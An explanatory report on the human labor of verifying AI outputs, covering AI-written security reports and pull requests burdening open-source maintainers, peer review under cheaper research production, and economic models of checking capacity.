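# Who Bears the Labor Cost of Verifying AI Outputs

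## What checking an AI output involves and how its cost is counted

Verifying, or checking, an AI output means establishing whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. AI systems now write code, scientific papers, bug reports and legal citations in minutes, but checking these outputs still takes skilled human time. Much of that time comes from people who did not ask for the output and are not paid to check it.

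Little CMS is an open-source library that other programs use to convert colors between devices. Its maintainer, who decides what enters the project (often a volunteer role), describes a small experiment in Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026). After repeatedly receiving security reports that nobody seemed to have read before sending, the maintainer added a comment to an unimportant part of the code, warning of a possible overflow, a common kind of memory error. The code below the comment looked dangerous but was safe because another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days, the maintainer received reports of a "high importance vulnerability" with no analysis or steps to reproduce the problem. Most of the senders never answered the maintainer's emails.

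The maintainer had set the trap and so could dismiss these reports at once. Anyone else would have had to trace where the data comes from, find the earlier check, make sure that no route through the program avoids it, and then write back, even though a comment in the code had been enough to prompt the claim.

### What counts as verification

Verification cost is the human time and any money needed to check an output to a stated standard. It depends heavily on that standard. Baltes, Cheong and Treude suggest in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) that a correction to documentation may need only a short description, while a change to login code needs tests and a detailed explanation.

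This report is mostly about time, but checking also costs money. *Alignment Debt* (2025), a study of the hidden work of making AI usable, lists paywalled journals and the price of mobile data among the obstacles to checking an answer in low-resource settings. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measures the cost of having an AI agent fact-check AI-written misinformation. For two cheap models, an article cost about 0.1 US cents to generate and over 20 cents to check. For more expensive models, checking cost only several times as much as generating. These figures include no human labor, so slow human readers can't fully explain the gap.

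Checking an output is a different task from detecting whether an AI wrote it. For Baltes and colleagues, review depends on whether the contributor verified the work, not on which tool wrote which part. Detection is also unreliable. Saffron, a maintainer of the forum software Discourse, writes in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* that careful AI-assisted code can be indistinguishable from human code. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of online discussions among programmers, quotes a developer who complained of a comment that "smells like AI but I just can't prove it".

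Even a perfect detector of AI involvement would be of limited help in judging whether a bug report is valid. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and compared those with visible AI involvement to others from the same project and quarter. Among reports that got a verdict, the share that maintainers confirmed differed by 0.37 percentage points, well within chance. Reports of bugs that an AI had found by itself had a valid rate about 11 points lower, though 62% of them never got a clear verdict. The term "AI slop" should therefore be kept for low-quality AI-generated material submitted with little or no checking, and not applied to AI-written work that the sender has tested and understood.

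Testing a model before release doesn't replace checking its individual outputs, because such tests give an average over many tasks. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone reading one of its bug reports still doesn't know whether that report is among the 5% that are wrong.

Fixing the problems a check finds is also separate work. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the handling of software flaws, adapts an international standard and separates "validation and prioritization" from "remediation". Its table of duties assigns validation to the vendor that receives the report and to any outside coordinator, but not to the finder or the reporter.

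### Who does the checking

The producer is the person who generates or submits the output, the recipient is the person or body it goes to, and the checker is whoever checks it. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, a programmer who tests AI-written code before sending it is both producer and checker. If the programmer skips the test, the first real check is left to someone else. Reviewers in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Economists use the term cost incidence for who ends up bearing a cost, regardless of who is formally responsible for it.

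In open-source software, the checkers are mainly maintainers. Contributors send them proposed changes, called pull requests, to accept or reject, along with reports of bugs and security flaws. Volunteers maintain the vast majority of this software, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In projects with one to five maintainers, the same people may also be the team that handles vulnerabilities, according to OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*. Companies also have salaried code reviewers, who read their colleagues' changes.

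Journal editors decide which manuscripts to send to outside experts, called peer reviewers or referees, and can reject a manuscript without sending it out (a desk rejection). Some editors are salaried, but many are academics who do the job for little or no pay. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid, as are most moderators of preprint servers, encyclopedias and forums, who decide what to allow and what to remove.

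### The steps of a check

Checking security reports begins with triage, a quick first sort to decide which ones deserve full review. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, Piotr Karwasz (ppkarwasz) proposed in early 2026 that the maintainers of Log4j, a logging library, label each report "serious" or "questionable" and let the questionable ones wait for weeks or months if necessary. Triage also means looking for duplicates. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, reports receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all of them AI-written, and usually three to five duplicates.

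The checker then tries to reproduce the claimed failure, which seems to take most of the effort. Liu and colleagues counted maintainers' actions in the first 30 days after reports without known AI involvement. They found an average of 0.41 triage actions, 1.01 validation actions (reproducing the failure or investigating the code) and 0.58 actions toward a resolution per report, so about half of the counted actions were validation. These counts cover only actions in discussion threads, though, and an afternoon of debugging may produce a single comment.

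A good reproducer, meaning a script or input that triggers the failure, can make this step quick, but a bad one adds work. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers (24%) that Liu and colleagues could identify as AI-generated, compared with 5% of the others. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

A real failure may not matter much, so someone has to judge its importance. For example, a malicious color profile could make the Little CMS library read a few bytes beyond the memory it should have used. The maintainer considered the flaw impossible to exploit and had already fixed it when someone entered it in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. More reports followed, in increasingly alarmed language.

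Rejecting a report also takes work. The Node.js maintainer in Adventures in Nodeland says that the goal of triage, more often than not, is to explain why the reported behavior lies outside the project's threat model, which defines the attacks the software is meant to withstand. Reporters who get no answer escalate. The maintainer now works with an AI agent and repeatedly challenges its conclusions until it produces either a long explanation for "the AI on the other side" or, more rarely, a case that the flaw is real.

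Among the invalid AI-involved reports that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected about 25% because the software was behaving as intended and 23% because the issue was out of scope (a report could be rejected for more than one reason). Maintainers needed to know the project to recognize either problem, because rerunning the reporter's test would not have exposed it.

The remaining work is repairing real faults, which isn't verification but usually takes the same people's time. Reporters often attach a proposed fix, but Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected about a third of these fixes even in reports they had confirmed as valid.

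### Why every reader pays again

Few scientific papers come with a script that can verify them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, breaks the work of checking a paper into parts. The reader has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for each, and work out the assumptions, including the unstated ones. The reader then has to check whether the evidence supports the claims, the methods suit the question, and the conclusions stay within the paper's limitations.

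Some of these parts take more work than others. A reviewer who knows the field can often form a first view of a paper's novelty and significance from the abstract and a figure. Checking validity, meaning whether the evidence, methods and reasoning support the claims, has no such shortcut. Ma attributes much of the work to prose. An author starts with something like a graph, in which claims rest on evidence and on other claims, and turns it into text that reads well from beginning to end. The reviewer then has to rebuild the graph. If an AI system wrote the text and the author never worked out the argument, the reviewer may be trying to rebuild a graph that never existed.

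The author organizes the argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If three referees spend six hours each on a manuscript, checking it takes 18 hours of labor. If the journal rejects it and the author submits it to another, three new referees may check it from scratch.

Ma offers an argument but no timings of reviewers at work. Ma also concedes that reviewers have more judgments of novelty and significance to make as submissions grow, and that some results can only be checked properly by redoing the research. The direction of the argument fits what programmers report. Saffron contrasts a contributor who spends a few minutes on prompts with an engineer who then needs many hours, or even days, to understand the result.

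*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 239 software practitioners, makes a related distinction between correctness and "reviewability". A correct change can be hard to review if it arrives without a rationale or evidence of testing, while an unfinished one can be easy if its author explains the intent and admits the uncertainties. So two equally correct outputs can take very different amounts of work to verify.

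### Counting the hours

Suppose that *N* reports arrive and each takes *t* hours to check. A share *p* proves valid (the confirmation rate), and each valid report takes *f* hours to repair. Checking then takes *Nt* hours and repair takes *Npf* hours, which gives:

Total work = *N*(*t* + *pf*)

There are *Np* valid reports. Dividing the total by that number gives:

Work per valid report = *t*/*p* + *f*

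The table shows this calculation for 100 reports, assuming each takes two hours to check and each valid one takes ten hours to repair. The numbers are illustrative.

| Confirmation rate | Checking | Repair | Total | Valid reports | Hours per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 hours | 50 hours | 250 hours | 5 | 50 |
| 15% | 200 hours | 150 hours | 350 hours | 15 | about 23 |

Better submissions greatly reduce the hours spent per useful result but increase the total workload by 40%. The curl project followed this pattern when its confirmation rate rose from below 5% to about 16%. The extra 100 hours are hardly wasted, since they repair ten more real faults. But a team with only 250 hours cannot do all the work, however good the reports are. Its checking capacity, the skilled hours available for verification in a given period, has not grown, and repairs draw on the same hours.

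If the confirmation rate rises to 15%, the team could keep the total at 250 hours by cutting *t* from two hours to one, which is the aim of tools that speed up checking, or by accepting only about 71 reports. With *t* at two hours, repair takes more time than checking once *p* passes *t*/*f*, or 20%.

Security reports to Log4j allow a rough estimate of checking time. Karwasz counted 50 from December 2025 through February 2026, after only 32 in the previous 17 months, and guessed that one in twenty described even a minor legitimate issue. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that each report takes two to eight unbudgeted hours. At that rate, checking the 50 reports would take 100 to 400 hours, or 40 to 160 hours for each valid one, not counting repairs. Robinson was speaking of maintainers in general, so the range for Log4j could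 be quite different.

A single value of *t* is a simplification. With triage, *t* is an average. If every report takes half an hour to sort, and the half that survive take three more hours each, the average is two hours per report. Stricter triage lowers that average but risks discarding a real flaw. The formula does not count the resulting harm to the software's users.

The length of an output also affects the cost of checking it. *NOVA* (2026), a formal model of AI-driven discovery, includes a stylized rule in which checking cost grows with the length of the output raised to a power of at least one. If that power were 1.5, doubling the length would multiply the cost by about 2.8. At some point a checker stops reading. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a discussion among users of the Julia programming language, a maintainer closed an AI-written pull request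 as slop, remarking that anyone could get an AI to write 20,000 unreviewed lines with fake tests. The maintainer invited the contributor to come back with smaller changes once the contributor had read and understood them.

The confirmation rate also needs a clear denominator, because many reports never get a verdict. Liu and colleagues reran every test and reviewed the findings internally before submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not settled the other 14. The confirmation rate is therefore 70% of all reports or 95% of decided ones. The 95% figure would be a poor guide to workload because it excludes the 14 open reports, which still need somebody's time.

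## Why the cost falls on recipients and when checking capacity runs short

The person who spends that time is usually the recipient, and a short economic argument explains why. It has four premises:

1. AI makes the output cheap to produce.
2. Nobody can tell whether the output is valid without doing some work.
3. Sending it costs next to nothing.
4. The recipient's mission, or the custom of the field, obliges the recipient to look.

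If all four hold, people will submit more than they would if they had to pay for the checking.

Suppose an accepted bug report is worth 20 hours of work to its sender, in money or reputation, and takes four hours to write. Sending one makes sense if its chance of acceptance is above 20% (4/20). If AI cuts the writing to 12 minutes, the break-even chance drops to 1%. If each report also takes the recipient two hours to check, a sender who had to spend those two hours too would want a chance of at least 11% (2.2/20). Senders submit the reports with chances between 1% and 11% only because somebody else does the checking. They can do this in good faith, since a 5% chance of having found a real bug may look well worth 12 minutes.

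The example leaves out what the recipient gains from a valid report. If a valid report is also worth 20 hours to the project, sender and project together come out ahead whenever the chance that a report is valid is above 5.5% (2.2/40), so fewer of the reports are wasteful. If it is worth 200 hours to the project, as a report of a serious security flaw could be, the joint break-even point falls to 1%, which is already the sender's own threshold. In that case there aren't too many reports, even though 99% of those near the threshold are wrong. The project still does all the checking. Recipients do this work whenever sending is free and they have to look, but whether there are too many submissions also depends on how much the valid ones are worth.

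### How effort used to filter submissions

In the example, each report took four hours to write, so people didn't submit any with less than a 20% chance of success. Nobody planned this effect, but it saved the recipient from spending time on those reports.

Recipients could also use effort as a sign of quality. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can reveal hidden quality if it is harder for bad candidates than for good ones. A freelancer who understands a job can quickly write an application that fits it. One who doesn't would need longer to write something equally convincing, and so sends a stock letter. The employer can learn a good deal from a glance at the letter, without testing anybody's skills. Once AI can write the tailored letter for either freelancer, the employer learns much less from that glance.

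Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured this in *Making Talk Cheap* using data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert split the data at the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

An AI model scored proposals from 0 to 18, with most of the weight on signs that the freelancer had read and understood the job post. Near-copies of the same freelancer's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. The measure of effort was the time between opening the job post and applying, taken from the website's click records.

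| Freelancer.com coding jobs | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 28.92 | 62.67 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average proposal score (0 to 18) | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation higher score | $25.67 | $14.85 |

In the last two rows, the post-ChatGPT period includes only jobs posted after March 26, 2024. Scores went up, but employers gave them less weight.

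They had good reason to. Before ChatGPT, individual freelancers wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent more time on them. In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI writing tool, and among proposals written with it, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring. The score had also predicted whether a hired freelancer would finish the job with a five-star rating, but it no longer did. That result rests on only 1,659 hires, though a sample that size would still have clearly shown an effect as large as the earlier one. Time spent on the proposal still predicted a five-star job, so effort was as relevant as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the text.

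Before ChatGPT, freelancers spent an average of only 1.47 minutes on an application, but that was enough to separate better candidates from worse ones.

Galdin and Silbert also use a model fitted to data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hire freelancers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5% and freelancers lose 4% of their total gains from the market, while employers are very slightly better off because lower prices make up for weaker hires. So losing a filter can hurt good senders more than recipients. However, the simulation holds the flow of applicants fixed, so it leaves out the extra reading employers would have to do if more people applied.

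Readers of scientific papers used the quality of the writing as a comparable shortcut. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To recognize AI assistance, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They treated an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and compared adopters with similar authors whose abstracts showed no sign of AI assistance.

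AI adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Across groups, the estimates ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This fits the idea that AI mainly saved people the effort of writing in a second language.

The researchers then looked at whether papers with more complex writing, meaning longer sentences and words, were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. They were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Word length is only a rough measure of polish, but promotional language showed the same reversal.

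A preprint from spring 2024 had only a few months to be published in a journal before the data end. A second test avoids this problem by using reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. The reversal appeared there too.

The output figures are less certain. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused the increase. Their detector checks only abstracts and probably misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text. Authors also post more papers during productive periods, so the detector is more likely to date their adoption of AI to one of those periods. The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models arrived, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

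Good English was never a fair test of good science, and many researchers are better off now that editors can't rely on it. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and reviewers may instead rely more on authors' pedigree and institutions, which would undo part of what outsiders gained from AI.

### Refusing to look, and checking before sending

Recipients can also ignore submissions, as employers on Freelancer.com did on a large scale. Applications per job more than doubled, but the number that employers considered, which Galdin and Silbert inferred from clicks and rankings, rose only about 40%, from about 12 to about 17. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level. Part of the burden therefore shifted back to applicants, including careful ones whose proposals nobody opened. The website ranks applications mostly by reputation, so newcomers' applications were probably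 the most likely to go unread.

The claim that recipients must look at what they are sent is stronger for security reports than for job applications. A security team that skips 50 reports might skip the one describing a flaw that attackers later use. An employer can easily refuse to read applications, because it needs only one good freelancer and loses little by overlooking another. Journal editors fall in between because they can desk-reject a paper, but their field expects them to read at least some of it first.

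Sending isn't always free, either. A few journals charge for submissions, and a programmer known to a project can lose its trust by sending poor work. But the risk to reputation does little to restrain people who have no reputation yet or don't plan to return. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications from people who had never won a job there rose from 12.5% to 20.7%.

Another objection is that careful senders check their work first, and many do. Liu and colleagues, for example, reran every test before reporting the bugs AI had found. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its outputs.

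Checking slows a sender down, so a few careless senders can produce most of the reports in a queue. If nine people each send one checked report and a tenth sends 30 unchecked ones, over three quarters of the reports are unchecked. The recipient can't tell from the text which reports were checked, so they have to check all of them. If a sender attaches evidence that is quick to confirm, the recipient saves time. Without that evidence, the sender's check makes the report more likely to be correct, but the recipient still has to check it.

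### A model of peer review with hidden quality

An editor who can no longer judge papers by their polish will look for other ways to direct reviewers' attention. Achim asks how well the best possible editor could do this as AI makes research cheaper to produce. The paper is purely theoretical, and its model has four steps:

1. Each researcher privately knows the quality of a project and chooses its scope, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. The editor can see the scope but not the quality. A larger scope costs more to produce, and better AI lowers that cost.
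2. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope.
3. Review establishes a paper's "verified value", its expected scientific contribution once someone has tested it. This value is higher for better projects, for broader ones and for deeper reviews. Deeper review takes more of the reviewers' time, and so, eventually, does a very broad scope.
4. Reviewers volunteer their time. They add hours until another hour costs them more than they think it is worth, judging by the average verified value per hour.

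Researchers care about the verified value of their own papers minus the cost of producing them. The editor tries to get the most verified value from the available hours.

Now suppose there are only two types of researcher, strong and weak. An hour of review usually establishes more when the research is good, so the editor would like to save the more valuable treatment for strong researchers. The editor therefore offers it only for projects with a large scope. A weak researcher can get the same treatment by producing a paper of that scope, and will do so unless:

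gain from the strong researcher's treatment ≤ extra cost of producing the larger scope

Suppose the gain from imitation is worth 10 units of effort to the weak researcher, and the extra scope takes 12. The weak researcher doesn't imitate, so scope works as a filter. If AI cuts the effort of production by three quarters, the extra scope takes only 3 units, and the weak researcher imitates.

The editor can respond by demanding a larger scope. If costs are proportional to scope, bringing the extra cost back up to 10 takes more than three times as much additional scope, and reviewers must review all of it. Achim proves that no finite supply of reviewer time can sustain this response as production costs approach zero.

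Alternatively, the editor can make imitation less attractive by reviewing strong papers less deeply and weak papers more deeply, until the difference is worth only 3 units. This also wastes time, because moving an hour from a weak paper to a strong one would establish more knowledge, but doing so would make imitation attractive again. The editor can also treat both types alike. In Achim's computed example, the editor first demands more and more scope from strong researchers, then narrows the difference between the two treatments, and finally treats both types the same. The decline stops at that point because imitation no longer brings any advantage that the editor has to prevent.

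Past a certain point, then, reviewers establish less knowledge in the same number of hours. Because each hour is worth less, they also offer fewer hours, which increases the loss. For example, suppose verified value grows with the square root of reviewer time, and the burden of each additional hour rises in proportion to the hours reviewers already give. If worse screening cuts verified value by 10% at unchanged hours, reviewers withdraw about 7% of their time, and the total loss is about 13%.

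All of this holds even when the number of researchers is fixed and each submits one project. More submissions would add to the burden.

If the editor could see quality directly, a weak researcher would gain nothing by imitating a strong one. Easier production would then make more projects worth submitting without harming screening. Achim shows that neither verified knowledge nor reviewer time would fall. Reviewers and technology are the same in both versions, so hidden quality accounts for the whole difference. The cost-shifting argument therefore depends most on the second of its four premises, that nobody can see validity without work. A reliable early sign of quality also becomes more valuable as production gets easier.

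When cheaper research production leads to less verified knowledge, society may be better or worse off. Suppose verified knowledge is worth 100 units, producing the research costs 30 and the reviewers' time costs 20, which leaves a surplus of 50. If cheaper production changes these figures to 95, 10 and 19, the surplus rises to 66. If production costs fall only to 28 instead, the surplus drops to 48. Reviewers may also have been spending too much or too little time to begin with, because they respond to the average value of an hour rather than the value of one more hour. Whether the surplus rises or falls, researchers keep the savings on production, while everyone who relies on the literature loses some verified knowledge.

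Achim derives only the direction of the effect, and only for production costs below an unspecified threshold. While costs are above that threshold, cheaper production may well increase verified knowledge. Once they fall below it, neither reviewer time nor verified knowledge can rise, by the general theorem, though both may stay flat. A strict decline requires a further condition, roughly that broad scope with lighter review saves more reviewer time for strong papers than for weak ones.

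The model also assumes that reviewers care about scientific value and not about, say, pleasing an editor, and that AI changes neither what they give up for each hour of reviewing nor how many hours a review takes. Even if AI doesn't help with checking, it could let scientists do more research in an hour. Each hour of reviewing would then mean giving up more research, and reviewers might withdraw faster than the model implies.

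### Deploying without checking

Achim counts only knowledge that reviewers have verified, but a company can also use an output that nobody has checked. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of the whole economy around that possibility. They give every task two costs, shown here in simplified form:

Cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

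Cost to verify = wage × time until errors show / checker's experience

A company gives a task to AI if automating it costs less than the human wage. It has a person check the result if checking costs less than the company has budgeted for it. Errors in a program that won't compile show up in milliseconds, while those in a venture investment can take years. With a wage of 100, experience of 10 and a budget of 500, the company can afford to have people check tasks whose errors show up within 50 hours. If experience falls to 5, the limit drops to 25 hours.

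The formula counts the whole wait toward the cost of checking, although the checker isn't working all that time. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for an investor or an auditor, but much less for a volunteer who reads a pull request and moves on.

The two costs sort tasks into four groups, of which the worrying one contains tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies in the model automate these anyway, because they save on wages now and bear only part of the cost if something goes wrong later. Catalini and colleagues calculate the harmful output as:

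Harmful output = AI work × unverified share × share that departs from what people wanted

If AI does 1,000 tasks and people verify 60% of them, 400 go unchecked. If 10% of the work goes wrong in this sense, 40 of those unchecked outputs are harmful. One of the paper's examples is a program that passes every test but contains a security flaw. The company's customers may discover it. The cost-shifting argument began with recipients who check the work for free, but here nobody checks it and the recipients bear the damage instead.

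Murray's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, describes companies whose AI systems produce more code than anyone can realistically review. The companies often ship it anyway. Catalini calls the result "technical debt" that will eventually come due.

The paper's central quantity is the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. The gap is an imperfect measure of risk. Suppose that out of ten tasks, AI can do six and people can check six, but only four are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet companies would still run two tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked tasks drive the risk, and use the gap as an approximation for periods when automation is expanding faster than checking.

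They also argue that automation erodes checking capacity over time. People learn to check by doing the work themselves, and AI is taking over the tasks beginners used to learn from. In the model, experience settles at the hours spent on work and practice divided by the rate at which skills fade. If automation halves those hours and nothing replaces them, experience eventually halves, and the cost of verification doubles if wages stay the same. Simulated practice could make up for the lost hours.

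As evidence, the paper cites a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The figure measures employment, so it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

The paper's claim that the gap is bound to widen is best read as largely a consequence of assuming that computers can't speed up human checking. In its model, computing power lowers the cost of automating every task but doesn't appear in the cost of human checking, so AI will eventually be able to do everything affordably while human checking lags behind. The paper does derive how experience and the verified share respond when companies automate more, practice more or set a bigger budget for checking. But it assumes that automation displaces the work people learn from, and it takes wages and budgets as given.

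### AI can check as well as produce

That treatment is the weakest point of both models, because AI also reduces the work of checking. It can rerun an analysis, test a proposed change or look up every citation. If the work of checking falls as fast as the work of producing, checking capacity won't necessarily run short.

Catalini and colleagues consider the case where AI does the checking. In their model, the cost of checking then also falls as computing power grows, and the measured gap closes. They add a penalty for shared errors, because a checker trained on similar data may accept the first system's mistakes.

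Such a penalty is plausible. Suppose one AI system gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a second catches nine out of ten of those errors. Then 1% of all outputs are wrong and undetected. If the two systems share blind spots and the second catches only three errors out of ten, that share rises to 7%. But the paper assumes the penalty is large without estimating it, and its conclusion that AI checking creates false confidence depends on the penalty's size. The penalty should be smallest where the check involves more than a second opinion, for instance where a script has to trigger the reported failure or a proof assistant has to accept every step of a proof.

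Catalini and colleagues define human verification in a way that will always make it look like a bottleneck. Once a check becomes measurable, like an automated test of a piece of code, they count it as ordinary work that AI can do, so human verification includes only what machines can't yet check. How much of it remains is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a lot between a mathematical proof and a business strategy.

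In Achim's model, if better tools shorten a review of a given depth, verified knowledge and the hours that reviewers volunteer both rise or stay level. The pessimistic result applies when production improves but checking doesn't. If both improve, the outcome depends on which improves faster, and the theorem about easier production doesn't settle that.

A recipient who has to check every submission saves time only if the time per submission falls by a larger factor than the number of submissions grows. On Freelancer.com, applications per job grew by a factor of about 2.2. An employer who read all of them, using tools that halved the time for each, would still have spent about 8% more time reading than before.

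## Software maintainers and AI-written code contributions

Open-source maintainers have the same problem as that employer, but they find it harder to ignore the queue because an unwanted pull request stays open until somebody closes it. That person is often a volunteer.

The most recent large survey of maintainers' pay seems to be from mid-2024, before most of the growth in AI-written contributions. More than 400 maintainers answered the survey, which was run by Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers. *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* gives the main result in its title. When the same people could select several sources of income, only 47% said they had none. Tidelift's previous survey had a similar gap, and *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work* explains that 20% of the self-described unpaid hobbyists did receive some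 income.

Even these figures may understate how much of the work is unpaid. According to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*, 19% of respondents received money from Tidelift, so the sample probably overrepresents paid maintainers. Only 24% did the work as part of a salaried job. Some respondents (16%) wanted no compensation.

### What a pull request asks of a maintainer

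A pull request consists of the changed lines, a description, and often a link to the bug report or feature request behind it. The project's servers usually build the software and run its tests automatically. A maintainer then has to decide whether the change belongs in the project, whether somebody else has already made it, whether it does what the description says, and whether it fits the design of the rest of the code. If something is wrong, the maintainer explains the problem and reviews the contributor's revision. Once a maintainer merges a change (accepts it into the project), the project's maintainers have to keep it working, often long after the contributor has left.

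An AI-written change can pass every test and still be wrong, because tests cover only the behavior that somebody thought to test. Suppose a program crashes when a setting is missing, and an AI agent adds a line that fills in a default value. The crash disappears and the tests pass, but the setting was missing because another part of the program had deleted it too early, and the program now runs with the wrong value. To reject the change with confidence, the maintainer has to find the real cause, which may be most of the work of fixing the bug.

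Human newcomers make this mistake too, but they used to take longer to turn it into a tidy patch with tests and a confident description. Hilary Carter leads research at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter writes that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first glance but lack architectural context, coherence or proper testing.

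A change can also be correct but not worth a maintainer's time. Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* three pull requests that a stranger to the project made with the AI model Claude. They correctly fixed spelling and grammar in code comments. Neil wondered why anyone would choose these over the other known problems in the code, concluded that the contributor wanted a busier public profile, and closed all three without comment.

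### The Linux Foundation survey

In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", according to *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. The estimate was 31% for large projects, meaning those with more than 50 contributors. Among all maintainers, 59% said contributions had increased since the rise of generative AI, as did 69% of those on large projects.

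News coverage has blurred what the 25% figure for large projects refers to. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as the share of changes that are "low quality or AI-generated". That category would include good code written with AI, so the Foundation's narrower wording is safer.

These are also guesses. As Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, the 25% comes from 111 respondents' estimates, and nobody counted the pull requests. The Foundation recruited respondents through its newsletters, social media, and partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. According to the invitation page, the Linux Foundation's *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development*, the survey was open to people who don't use AI, and participants were offered a discount on the Foundation's training courses. Such a sample probably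 leans toward people already involved in the Foundation's projects who have strong opinions about AI.

Among maintainers of large projects, 63% named burnout as a concern, and 60% named the quality of contributions. This gap means little, because it would be only three people among 100 respondents, and large projects supplied only part of the sample. Burnout among maintainers also predates the surge in AI-written code. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 44% of maintainers cited burnout as a reason for quitting or considering quitting, in what was apparently Tidelift's 2024 survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether burnout has increased.

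Respondents who use AI estimated that it cut their coding time by 52% and their review time by more than 40%. Yet 64% of maintainers on large projects said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Both findings can be true because the savings are averages across all respondents who use AI, including those on small projects, and a review that takes less work can still wait longer in a queue.

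The time contributors save could even lengthen the review queue. If they used all of it to write more changes, they would send about 2.1 times as many, and reviewers would have 25% more work in total even if they spent 40% less time on each change. Contributors don't use all of it that way, but Goodtech's *Un quart des pull requests open source sont du « AI slop »* reports that 66% use the time to clean up old code and 63% to build new features, both of which need review. The saving on discussing proposals was only 19%, and 21% of respondents said AI made them slower on complex tasks.

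About six in ten contributors said they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This is compatible with a slop rate of 25% if much of the slop comes from a few careless contributors. The survey may have missed them, since they are unlikely to read the Linux Foundation's newsletters.

About one in five contributors never disclose that they used AI, though many maintainers would like them to. CNCF (2026), the foundation behind much of the software that runs cloud services, surveyed its own projects and found that over half of respondents wanted disclosure in every case and another 20% wanted it in specific cases. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 35% of the 119 people who answered the question said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use, and 10% said it banned AI contributions. About a quarter of projects had no way of verifying AI-assisted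 contributions. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet contributions.

Most maintainers (71%) agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start contributing. But more maintainers said that new contributors now need extra mentoring than said they need less, and the mentors also review the code.

### Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted cases instead of asking for estimates. They searched 10,000 popular, mature projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code, for pull requests with a term such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. Maintainers often rename or label a pull request this way when they reject it. After removing 173 irrelevant results, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 people.

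The first dates from July 2024, and for the next year there were never more than five a month. The monthly number rose to 50 in October 2025, 62 in January 2026 and a peak of 342 in May 2026, followed by 327 in June and 335 in July. The data end there, so these last three months could be the start of a plateau or a pause in the growth.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had flagged pull requests, and half of those projects had fewer than five. Two well-known libraries accounted for 42% of all flagged pull requests. Transformers, which developers use to run AI models, had 454, and Click, which they use to build command-line programs, had 291.

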